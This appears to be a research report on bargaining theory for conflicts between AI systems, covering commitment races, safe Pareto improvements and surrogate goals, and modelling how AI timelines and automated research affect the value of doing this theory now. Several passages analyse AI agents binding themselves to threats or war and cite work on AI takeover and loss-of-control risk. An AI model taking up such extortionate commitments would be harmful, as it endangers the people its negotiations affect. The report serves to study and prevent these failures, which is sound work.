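# How AI timelines and automated research affect the value of working on bargaining theory now

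## Bargaining theory for AI conflict and the question of timing

Bargaining theory studies how agents who want different outcomes divide something between them, and why they sometimes end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off. Economists and political scientists developed it to study wages, treaties and wars. A few researchers now apply it to advanced AI systems, which may one day negotiate with each other on behalf of companies or governments, or in pursuit of their own goals. They want to know how such negotiations could end in disaster and what people could do beforehand to prevent it. AI systems may become capable researchers before these negotiations take place, so the value of doing this work now depends heavily on timing.

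"Bargaining" here means any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses the word this way, following Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. AI systems might bargain over shares of computing power, a legal settlement, or the values that two parties will write into a successor they train together. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described what he sees as the central case to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. Two companies or governments each build an AI system, and the systems then meet in a situation where their interests partly conflict. Oesterheld gave the high-stakes example of territorial disputes between nuclear powers, with AI systems making some of the decisions.

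### Why agents fight when fighting costs them all

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly when all the agents involved would have preferred the same alternative outcome. Wars usually fit this description. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes the model that political scientists use for wars. Two sides want the same resources. War gives each side a chance of winning all of them, minus what the fighting destroys, while a bargain guarantees each side a share and destroys nothing. Some division of the resources would therefore have been better for both sides than war, and the puzzle is why intelligent agents would fail to agree on it.

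DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answers by distinguishing what is best in hindsight from what is best beforehand. In hindsight, there is always some agreement that both sides would have preferred to costly conflict. But an agent has to choose its strategy while still unsure about the other side, and the strategy that looks best then may carry a real risk of war. DiGiovanni traces this uncertainty to two sources.

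One reason bargaining can fail is private information. The two sides could avoid fighting by dividing the pot according to each side's chance of winning, but they would have to agree on those chances. Suppose each side has private reasons to think it has a 70% chance of winning a pot of 100 units, and would lose 10 units by fighting whether or not it wins. Each side then values war at 60 units and will accept no less, but 100 units can't be divided to give both sides 60. Talking may not help, because each side gains by overstating its strength and the other may have no way to check. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse than usual between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new.

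The other source of conflict is commitment made before knowing the other side's commitment, and it would remain even if both sides knew the odds of winning exactly. Splitting what is at stake in proportion to those odds is only one of many bargains that both sides would prefer to war. If war is terrible enough, both would even prefer a bargain that gives one side nearly everything. An agent that irrevocably commits to demanding that much before the other has chosen may well get it, while an agent that waits to see the other's demand loses its chance to influence it. Both therefore have a reason to commit without seeing the other's demand, and the resulting demands may be incompatible.

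In the older literature on war, "commitment problems" means almost the reverse. In Goldstein's account, a bargain fails because neither side can trust the other to keep it, for instance when one side is growing stronger and will want to reopen the terms. AI systems might have less of that problem because they might be able to make promises that others can verify, for example by handing a negotiation to a subagent whose instructions are open to audit. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that this ability makes new kinds of cooperation possible but also lets several parties lock in demands that cannot all be met.

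DiGiovanni expects capable agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict. Greedy demands should also be uncommon, in DiGiovanni's view, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. The claim is only that the losses from conflict do not by themselves rule it out, even among very capable agents.

### Two kinds of cooperation problem

People who hear that AI systems might fail to cooperate tend to think of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2. This is a collective action problem, because both players prefer the same alternative, 3 each, and lack only a way to reach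 it.

Players who are computer programs, or who can act through them, can cooperate if each submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the other player defects and the one who switched gets 2 at best, so neither wants to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Real institutions offer rough analogues. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions climate bills that would bind a country only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

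Bargaining problems are harder. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives these payoffs: a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1, two who swerve get 3 each, and two who dare get −9 each. Every outcome except the crash is efficient, meaning that no change could help one driver without hurting the other, but the drivers disagree about which of these outcomes to choose. Being able to make binding agreements does not settle the disagreement. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 3 to each on average, but a driver who expects to dare while the other swerves expects 5 and will refuse. If both drivers expect this, no deal exists that both would sign.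 Even a driver who privately expects less has a reason to claim to be certain of getting 5.

Being able to read each other's code does not guarantee agreement either. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting slot. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both principals get 0. Suppose each side thinks the other will probably submit a program that holds out for its own favourite slot but yields to a program that never budges. Given that belief, each side's best choice is to submit a program that never budges. Both do so, and the assistants fail to agree on a slot.

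According to DiGiovanni, the obstacle in a collective action problem comes from the circumstances, and better technology for making and checking promises can remove it. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is another agent with different aims, and that agent may be growing more capable too. Oesterheld made the related point to Filan that a system trained to respond well to its surroundings, including other agents, can still end up in an outcome that is bad for everyone.

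### Commitment races

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by binding itself to a demand before the other does, so both have a reason to hurry and may end up bound to incompatible demands. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the best-known statement of the idea. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it happen. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Whether a commitment counts as "first" depends less on when it is made than on what each party has learned about the other by then.

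Kokotajlo's post also gives an example in which neither side is greedy. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another formula for a reasonable division, which can give a different answer. Years later the two systems meet, and their earlier decisions commit them to all-out war. Kokotajlo described the post's claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and was not certain that the problem is big.

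Two common proposals for avoiding this kind of conflict can fail. In the first, an AI system demands, say, 60% of a resource but promises to back down if it learns that the other system has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni argues in the agenda that a system that will back down when challenged invites the challenge, so each system may prefer to stay rigid. In the second, a system demands a fair share and rejects unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. This avoids conflict if the other side does the same or adjusts its demand in response, but not if the other side has deliberately avoided learning about the policy.

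### Safe Pareto improvements

The most developed proposal is to change what happens when agents' demands conflict, without changing the demands themselves. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or on what would have happened without the change.

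Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative without knowing how that representative will play. If both representatives claim the desert with an army behind them, the resulting war is worth −3 to each country. The countries could instead jointly instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home and treat a clash of unarmed claims as though it were worth −3 to each country, although it is actually worth 1 to each. The new game has the same structure as the original, so the representatives should make the same claims. The countries then get 1 each whenever they would otherwise have gone to war. The argument depends on the plausible assumption that people play games with the same structure in the same way.

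An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the gain. Two AI systems divide 100 units. With probability 0.7 their demands are compatible; one gets 60 and the other 40, each equally often, so each gets 50 on average. With probability 0.3 both insist on 60 and they go to war. Each is equally likely to win, but the fighting destroys 80 units, so the winner takes 20, the loser takes nothing, and each expects 10. If both had committed to simulate the war instead of fighting it, and to honour the result, the winner would take all 100 units and each would expect 50 rather than 10.

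| | Probability | Each side expects, with a real war | Each side expects, with a simulated war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands are compatible | 0.7 | 50 | 50 |
| Demands clash | 0.3 | 10 | 50 |
| Overall | 1.0 | 38 | 50 |

The expected payoff rises from 38 to 50 with no change in either side's demands, and that condition matters a lot. Suppose one side demands 60 and the second would accept the remaining 40 because war is worth only 10 to it. If a simulated war is available, refusing is worth 50, so the second side would refuse. The first side would then expect only 50 instead of 60, which would give it a good reason to stay out of the arrangement. The agents therefore have to bargain as if failure still meant a real war, and each has to convince the other that it will do so.

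A surrogate goal is another way to get the same effect. An agent builds a successor with an additional goal that doesn't interfere with the original one, and the successor cares about the additional goal slightly more. Anyone trying to extort the successor then does slightly better by threatening the additional goal. The successor gives in about as often as before, so the threatener has no less to gain. But carrying out the threat destroys nothing that the agent originally valued.

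Agents might not sign up to an SPI even if it would benefit them all. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. These programs first work out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out; otherwise they stick to the original plans. In the meeting example, two such programs could replace the clash with a meeting in the third slot, worth 1 to each principal instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player always prefers a program that renegotiates. One assumption is that nobody will punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. The model also assumes that both sides commit simultaneously and read each other's code exactly, which real AI systems may not be able to do.

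Agents might also insist on different SPIs, in which case they would have to bargain over which one to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial answer, again under assumptions about beliefs. Some games also lack some kinds of SPI. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that the kind they study becomes considerably more common when players can also commit to pay each other. In 2023, DiGiovanni called SPIs the closest thing to a solution he knew of, though not a sure one.

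### Who does this work, and for whom

The field is small. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote their paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research organisation that works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Oesterheld works on the subject at Carnegie Mellon, where he began as a doctoral student of Vincent Conitzer. Oesterheld's co-author Nathaniel Sauerberg is at the University of Texas at Austin.

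CLR most wants to reach technical staff at AI companies who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments, and who may never have come across the theory. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out an SPI later, share such examples with the companies' safety teams, and write a plain case for keeping SPIs possible where that takes little effort. It is not asking for expensive changes to how companies train their models. CLR also plans to measure which parts of the research AI models can do, so that it can delegate those parts to them.

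This work prepares for future decisions, and it could fail to affect them in two ways. A result could come too late. DiGiovanni concedes in a note to the agenda that conflicts might break out before anyone puts SPIs into practice. AI systems could also have found the result anyway, and according to the same agenda they will probably use SPIs by default. How likely each outcome is depends on one's timelines, the probabilities one gives to different dates for the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). It also depends on how quickly theory reaches practice and how soon AI systems can do this kind of research well. In the example with 100 units, the simulated war is worth 12 units to each side. Researchers working today add those 12 units only if their result reaches whoever sets the two systems' bargaining policies in time and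 the systems would not have arrived at the same arrangement without it.

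## When a result obtained now makes a difference

A small model shows how a result's arriving in time and not being redundant depend on a few dates. The model was built for this report and its numbers are invented, so it can show which dates matter but not when they will fall.

### Three dates and two windows

The model has six quantities:

- d is the date of the binding decision, the last decision by a developer or an AI system that the result could still influence. A company that permanently hands its negotiations to an AI system makes such a decision on the day of the handover.
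- h is the date on which a human result begun today becomes usable. It includes the research itself and the implementation lag, the time between obtaining a result and using it in a binding decision.
- m is the date on which people can use and trust an equivalent result made by AI systems. AI systems may produce the result earlier, but someone still has to check it.
- δ is the time by which groundwork brings m forward. Groundwork is human work whose purpose is to make later AI research faster or more reliable, such as scoped questions and tests.
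- B is the benefit if the result is used in time.
- q is the chance that the result is correct and relevant.

Direct work on theory pays only if the binding decision falls on or after h and before m. Before h, the human result isn't ready. From m onwards, the decision-makers would have had the AI-made result anyway. The direct value of theory is therefore

B × q × P(h ≤ d < m),

where P is the probability of the condition in brackets. Groundwork has a value of the same form, with its own q:

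B × q × P(m − δ ≤ d < m).

Groundwork moves the AI-made result from m to m − δ, which helps only if the decision falls within the time gained.

In the earlier example of two AI systems dividing 100 units, a simulated war was worth 12 units to each side. Suppose B is those 12 units, q is 0.25, and the decision has a 40% chance of falling between h and m. Direct theory is then worth 12 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.2 units to each side.

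In the four cases below, times are in years from now. Each case assumes that a human result takes four years to become usable (h = 4) and that groundwork saves AI researchers six months (δ = 0.5).

| Case | d | m | Direct theory pays if d is in | Groundwork pays if d is in | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | no date (m comes before h) | 1.75 to 2.25 | Groundwork only |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 to 7 | 6.5 to 7 | Direct theory only |
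| 3 | 15 | 9 | 4 to 9 | 8.5 to 9 | Neither |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 4 to 20 | 19.5 to 20 | Direct theory only |

In case 1, human theorists would finish two years after the decision. AI systems would finish only three months after it, so groundwork that saves them six months would let them finish in time. In case 2, the theorists would finish two years before the decision, while AI systems would finish a year after it and would still be late even with the groundwork.

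In Case 3, the decision is fifteen years away and the theorists need only four, yet their work makes no difference because AI systems supply the same result six years before the decision. In Case 4, the decision is also fifteen years away, but trusted AI-made theory takes twenty, so only the human result arrives in time. Whether early theory makes a difference therefore depends on the order of d, h and m, not on long timelines alone.

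In case 4, people make a binding decision about AI bargaining five years before they can rely on AI systems for the theory. This could happen if developers trust AI systems to negotiate long before they trust them to do conceptual research, meaning research whose results can't be checked by experiment or formal proof. The dates tend to move together, because fast progress in AI brings forward both the decisions and the AI-made results. Multiplying the chance that d comes after h by the chance that d comes before m would therefore wrongly treat the two as independent.

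The direct window is m − h years wide and disappears if AI systems reach the result first. The groundwork window is always δ wide, so groundwork always has some chance of making a difference, but that chance is small if δ is small and d could fall anywhere over many years. The two windows can also overlap. With m = 7 and d = 6.75, either kind of work would deliver the result in time, so doing both would not double the benefit.

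The formula gives the value of having a human result at all, not the value of starting today rather than later. If nothing else changes, work that starts t years later becomes usable t years later. Starting now is therefore better than waiting only if d falls between h and h + t, and before m. In case 4, theorists could start in year 11 and still finish in time, so someone who accepts case 4 still needs a reason not to wait.

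### Ord's reasons to work early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered this question for all work on risks to humanity's long-term future. His main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that a different part of the problem mattered more. In the model, nearsightedness lowers q for work done long before d.

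Ord set four considerations against it:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which does more good the earlier it happens. It raises the q of all the work that follows.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence, or making an organisation run better. It shortens the time that later results take and may raise their q.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours, until the field had reached everyone easy to reach. In the model, growth also shortens the time that later results take.
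- Serial depth means that some research consists of steps that can't run in parallel, as the second floor of a building has to wait for the first. Adding people won't shorten h much for such research, so someone has to start at least h years before d.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. He noted that examples from the business literature involve a couple of years at most, which would justify starting a few years early but not decades early.

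He concluded that general resources and course setting should come first, and most of the specific research later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. This guess combines several losses that the model separates. The work might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, which lowers q. Others might have done it anyway, as in case 3. Later tools might also have made it easier, so a later start would have a shorter h and need less labour. A bargaining theorist who thinks the assumptions of program games will survive, but expects AI systems to prove the theorems soon, should worry about m and not much about q.

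Ord's advice also depended on having a lot of time. He took his horizon of 25 to 35 years from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. Twelve years later, even if those dates still held, only 14 to 24 years would be left, and many people now plan for much less. A shorter horizon weakens the case for growing the field as well as the case for waiting. A field that grows by 15% a year is about 66 times as large after 30 years, but only about twice as large after five.

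Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing or helps attract people and money. Bargaining theory for AI is such a small field that this exception could cover much of its work. But the exception would justify that work by its effect on later researchers, not by any theorem that somebody uses at d.

### How much work others will do

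Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive can favour specific work now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. He argued that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it. An extra unit then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people will have done by the time they need the answer. If the later problem will receive ten times as much work, an extra unit on it does a tenth as much good.

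His first model multiplies three ratios, using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI was less likely.

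The second model assumes that work today causes proportionally more work in future. The calculation then uses each problem's past work instead of its total work and omits the nearsightedness term. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later problem by a factor of about 1.5. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions. Either conclusion is fragile because the inputs varied so much. In the first model, the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153.

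AI may do a great deal of the later work on bargaining theory. Suppose returns to research are logarithmic, and AI researchers will have done a hundred times as much work as people by the time of a late decision. An extra year of human work aimed at that decision then loses about 99% of its value. Case 3 is the limiting case, in which the loss is 100%.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. Each year the funder spends some money on research or on influence over AI developers and saves the rest. For every year in which AGI might arrive, the model multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance of success given the research and influence built up by then. It discounts later years slightly for the risk of other disasters, adds up the results, and searches for the spending plan with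 the highest total.

The best spending rate depends strongly on timelines. For a problem of medium difficulty, it averages about 30% of the funder's capital a year over the 2020s if the median date for AGI is 2030, about 12% if it is 2040, and 10% if it is 2050. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% or less. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off, because their success curve is S-shaped. Early spending on a hard problem achieves little until the funder nears the steep part of the curve, so it may be better to save up to reach it. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve has no flat start, so the first units of work always achieve the most. The model with d, h and m is closer to the S-shape, since an unfinished result is worth nothing in it.

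Cook and Corlouer's answer also depends on how fast money grows, how quickly returns diminish, and how fast old research loses its relevance, which they put at 3% a year. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. Bargaining theory depends less on how current models work, so it may keep its value longer. But it could lose its value all at once if real AI systems turn out to be unable to read each other's code as the theorems assume. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate was faster for both highly serial and highly parallel research than for research in between, which surprised them.

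The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, said he had thought about some for only five minutes. A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives an optimal rate of at most 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. That model puts some value on money left over after AGI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer count only success. The simpler model's author doesn't believe it is correct, but thinks it might still be right in the ways that matter.

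Cook and Corlouer say the biggest weakness of their model is how it treats research by others, especially for people with long timelines. Others might solve the problem first and make the funder's research redundant, which the model can represent only crudely, through a higher discount rate. They suggested a very different kind of model, in which the funder's research only speeds up progress that would happen anyway. In the model with d, h and m, a human result means that someone has the answer at h instead of m, which matters only if a decision falls between those dates.

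*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understand the problem, but the problem is more neglected if timelines are short. The paper concludes that which timelines to focus on depends on the kind of work. For preventing an AI takeover, it favours focusing on scenarios two to ten years away, with direct work aimed at the near end of that range. For making the future better in worlds without a takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on scenarios more than ten years away.

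Bargaining theory mostly belongs in the second group, and Forethought's list of ways such a future could go wrong includes threats. But part of Forethought's reason is that humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on longer timelines, which makes improvements to the future more likely to count. Forethought was unsure whether people could make larger improvements in those worlds. In the same note, it expected slower progress after automation in the later scenarios, with a longer period in which people can employ human-level AI researchers. For a bargaining theorist, that makes case 3 more likely. Forethought also pointed out that delaying some work for long timelines has downsides, and it described the whole analysis as rough.

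### Whether to wait for better tools

Ord's point about later tools has an exact counterpart in computing. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a researcher waits s months and then buys a new machine, a calculation that would take N months on today's machine will finish s + N × 2^(−s/18) months from now. Starting at once is best for any calculation shorter than about 26 months, but a 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year first.

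If AI tools doubled the speed of theoretical research every 18 months, the same formula would apply to the four-year project in the cases above. The theorists should wait 16 months and would finish after 42 months instead of 48. But the formula assumes that whoever starts now must keep using the tools they started with. If researchers can adopt new tools continuously, a project that starts today finishes after about 27 months, and waiting would only delay it. Waiting does save labour, since each month of work achieves more later on. That is a good reason to wait if the theorists have something else useful to do and d is far away, but not if d is close.

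In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a similar choice for AI safety research in general. The paper models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company can pause development once, for 12 months, and use the freed computing power for safety research. The value of a short pause is the knowledge gained multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger from the current model during the pause. An early pause protects more of the remaining period, while a late one may benefit from better AI researchers.

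In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% without a pause and 15% with an immediate one. The 75% figure comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from data. Pausing immediately remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of early knowledge stops applying to later models but productivity stays the same, waiting two months gains almost nothing. If both happen, it is best to pause after about nine months, and the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%. In this scenario, the nearsightedness and better tools that Ord describes each make little difference alone, and together they change the risk by only three percentage points.

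*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), examines safety research done with computing power that would otherwise serve customers. It finds that such research should generally come early relative to customer use. To reverse this, the productivity of safety research would, at a minimum, have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the period. A schedule that starts with over a third of computing power in safety research and then tapers off leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, compared with 58% for a constant share that imposes the same loss on customers.

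How far Gan's argument for starting early applies to bargaining theory depends on how many decisions there are. Gan studies loss of human control, and in his models the danger builds up month by month, so new knowledge starts to protect people at once. If there is only one binding bargaining decision, a result ready ten years early does no more good than one ready the day before. If AI systems will make many bargaining commitments over several years, an early result can improve more of them, so the argument applies.

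### Partial results, diminishing returns and harm

In the model with d, h and m, a result has either its full value or none. In practice, a partial theory may be useful. A developer who knows that some commitments would rule out safe Pareto improvements could avoid those commitments without knowing which improvement to use. Suppose such a warning is usable after 18 months and worth a quarter of B. In case 1 it would arrive six months before the decision, so direct theory would have some value after all. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge a similar gap in their model, which has no outcomes between success and failure.

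B and q also leave out diminishing returns. They describe one result, so a funder can't multiply them by the number of people hired. The first few theorists will probably take the best questions, leaving the next few to add less. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, the eleventh researcher-year adds about ten times as much as the hundred-and-first. That favours a field as small as this one, but he warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

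The model's most serious omission is harm. It gives a wrong or irrelevant result a value of zero, but a result that people misapply could have negative value. A developer who installed a simulated war, but didn't make the AI systems bargain as though failure still meant a real war, could lose the other side's cooperation. Developers might also commit their systems too early to one formula for fair division, as in Kokotajlo's example. Suppose a result is worth 3 units on average when it arrives in the right window, and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 20 units. The expected harm is 2 units, which cancels most of the gain.

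A result can also do harm before the period in which theory is useful. In case 3, a human result has no benefit, because AI systems produce the same one in year 9. But developers could misuse the human result from year 4 onwards, and a commitment they make in year 5 may be impossible to undo once the better version is available.

Groundwork could also bring the decision date, d, forward along with m. Gan's companion paper allows for safety research that advances AI capabilities as a side effect. Groundwork could do this if the questions and tests that make AI systems better at bargaining theory also make them better at other research. In case 1, groundwork lets the AI-made result arrive three months before the decision, so if the decision came forward by more than three months, the result would be late again.

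## How long theory takes to reach practice, and how long there may be

A result from human researchers can affect a binding decision only if it reaches an AI system in time. The history of safe Pareto improvements isn't encouraging. The basic idea dates from 2016, and ten years later CLR was still preparing to explain it to AI companies. Some forecasters now expect AI systems to take over AI research as early as 2027.

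### The steps from theorem to trained system

A theoretical result typically goes through six steps before it changes what an AI system does. Researchers prove it under strong assumptions, relax those assumptions, turn what still holds into advice a developer can follow, and test that advice on real models. A company then has to adopt the advice, and its decision has to affect a system it trains or deploys. The steps can overlap, but a delay in one often holds up the others.

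The first formal result on SPIs took about five years. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. The term comes from Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Oesterheld and Conitzer published their formal theory in 2021. An idea can wait a long time for its first formal result, because nobody can prove much about it until someone finds a precise definition.

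Work on relaxing the assumptions began before the formal theory existed. In 2018, Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* named private information as one of two main obstacles. Suppose a threatener would lose 10 by carrying out a threat against an agent's original goal, and either 8 or 14 by carrying out one against the surrogate. An agent that doesn't know which can't tell how readily it should give in to surrogate threats. If it gives in often enough to attract a threatener who would lose 14, it makes threats more profitable than before for one who would lose 8, and so invites more threats. Baumann published two short models of such problems in December 2019. *Surrogate goals and private information* covers a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out a threat. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* covers agents who are unsure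 of each other's values but know how unsure everyone is.

Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the formal theory. In the earlier example of two countries that want the same desert, both do better if they tell their representatives to leave the armies at home than if they give no special instructions. But a country could give other instructions, such as to claim the desert whatever happens, and the theory didn't show that the SPI was better than all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to close this gap in 2024 with a method that improves on whatever programs the players would otherwise have chosen.

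Their result needs further work too. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished research suggests that the core argument doesn't depend on both sides committing simultaneously, but CLR has yet to check this carefully. One of the 2024 paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the other side a fallback unconditionally, which makes it exploitable. It is also unclear which SPIs would still work if agents couldn't verify exactly how their counterparts would have acted in other circumstances. Theorists could spend years on such questions with no obvious point at which to stop.

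Advice for developers can stall because researchers haven't settled what the advice should be. For example, DiGiovanni describes two precise versions of the condition that an SPI must not lead either side to demand more. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had stayed out. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni doesn't yet know whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, developers may need to plan more carefully which decisions they make before giving an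 AI system a surrogate goal.

CLR is still planning its tests on models, apart from a preliminary example. It intends to start with ordinary chat conversations, move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and then use more elaborate simulated settings. Some tests would check whether a model understands what an SPI is, and others whether it makes a high-stakes commitment without looking into the alternatives, even when it has the time and tools to do so. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. Researchers may have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models, which could cause further delay.

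A company that accepts the theory may still be slow to adopt advice based on it. DiGiovanni warns that interventions meant to keep SPIs available could have large, harmful side effects, so a careful company would want to test them first. It would also have to take staff away from problems that already affect its customers.

Once a company agrees, the advice takes effect when the company trains its next model or changes how it uses an existing one. This last step could be quick. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, advice that came too late for one model could reach another within months. But outside researchers can't test models they don't have access to, so their evidence would usually be about older ones.

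### How much of the decade was unavoidable

Much of the delay probably happened because few people worked on the subject. In a field this small, one person changing jobs can stop progress for a year. An older list by the Center on Long-Term Risk has six articles from 2017 to 2021 devoted entirely to surrogate goals or SPIs. Baumann wrote four of them, all by the end of 2019. The other two, the paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer and a piece by Vojta Kovarik on objections to surrogate goals, came out in 2021.

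The 2024 result builds on program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, so the theorists also did not have to wait for mathematical tools from elsewhere. A larger group could have attempted something like the 2024 paper several years earlier.

Some of the delay was harder to avoid. Oesterheld could not find the gap in the theory until there was a theory, and DiGiovanni and colleagues could not try to close it until someone had noticed it. Ord calls this serial depth, and hiring more people would have helped only a little. Tests on general-purpose AI systems also had to wait for systems that could negotiate, which nobody had in 2017. Perhaps three or four of the ten years were unavoidable, though this is a guess based on the order in which the results appeared.

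If that guess is roughly right, the remaining steps could take less time than the past decade suggests, though they may still take about that long if the field stays small.

### Two cases from economics

Economists have put theory into practice much faster when someone needed it by a deadline. The best-known examples are the system that assigns new doctors to US hospitals and the US government's radio spectrum auctions.

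In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, which gives a procedure for matching two groups whose members rank each other. The resulting matching is always stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The American medical match first used a redesigned procedure of this kind in 1998, 36 years later, which looks like an even longer lag than that of SPIs.

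The comparison is misleading, however. The medical match had used a procedure much like Gale and Shapley's since the early 1950s, before they published theirs, and the economist Alvin Roth showed the connection in 1984. By the mid-1990s, medical students were complaining that the match favoured hospitals over applicants. Its organisers asked Roth for a new design in 1995 and were using it less than three years later, a much shorter lag than the one from the theorem.

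Roth and his colleague Elliott Peranson also had to handle a case the theorem didn't cover. Some doctors apply as couples who want jobs near each other, and with couples a stable matching may not exist. They tested their procedure on data from past years, without waiting for a theory that covered every complication, and found that it nearly always worked well enough.

Theory reached practice even faster in the spectrum auctions. Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission to auction licences in August 1993, and the first auction took place in July 1994. Economists had studied auctions for decades, but mostly sales of a single item. The commission wanted to sell many licences, and the value of one could depend on which others a bidder won, since a telephone company may want neighbouring regions. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were advising companies that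 planned to bid, proposed selling the licences simultaneously over many rounds, so that bidders could change their plans as prices rose. They drew on existing theory, although there was not yet a full theory of such auctions.

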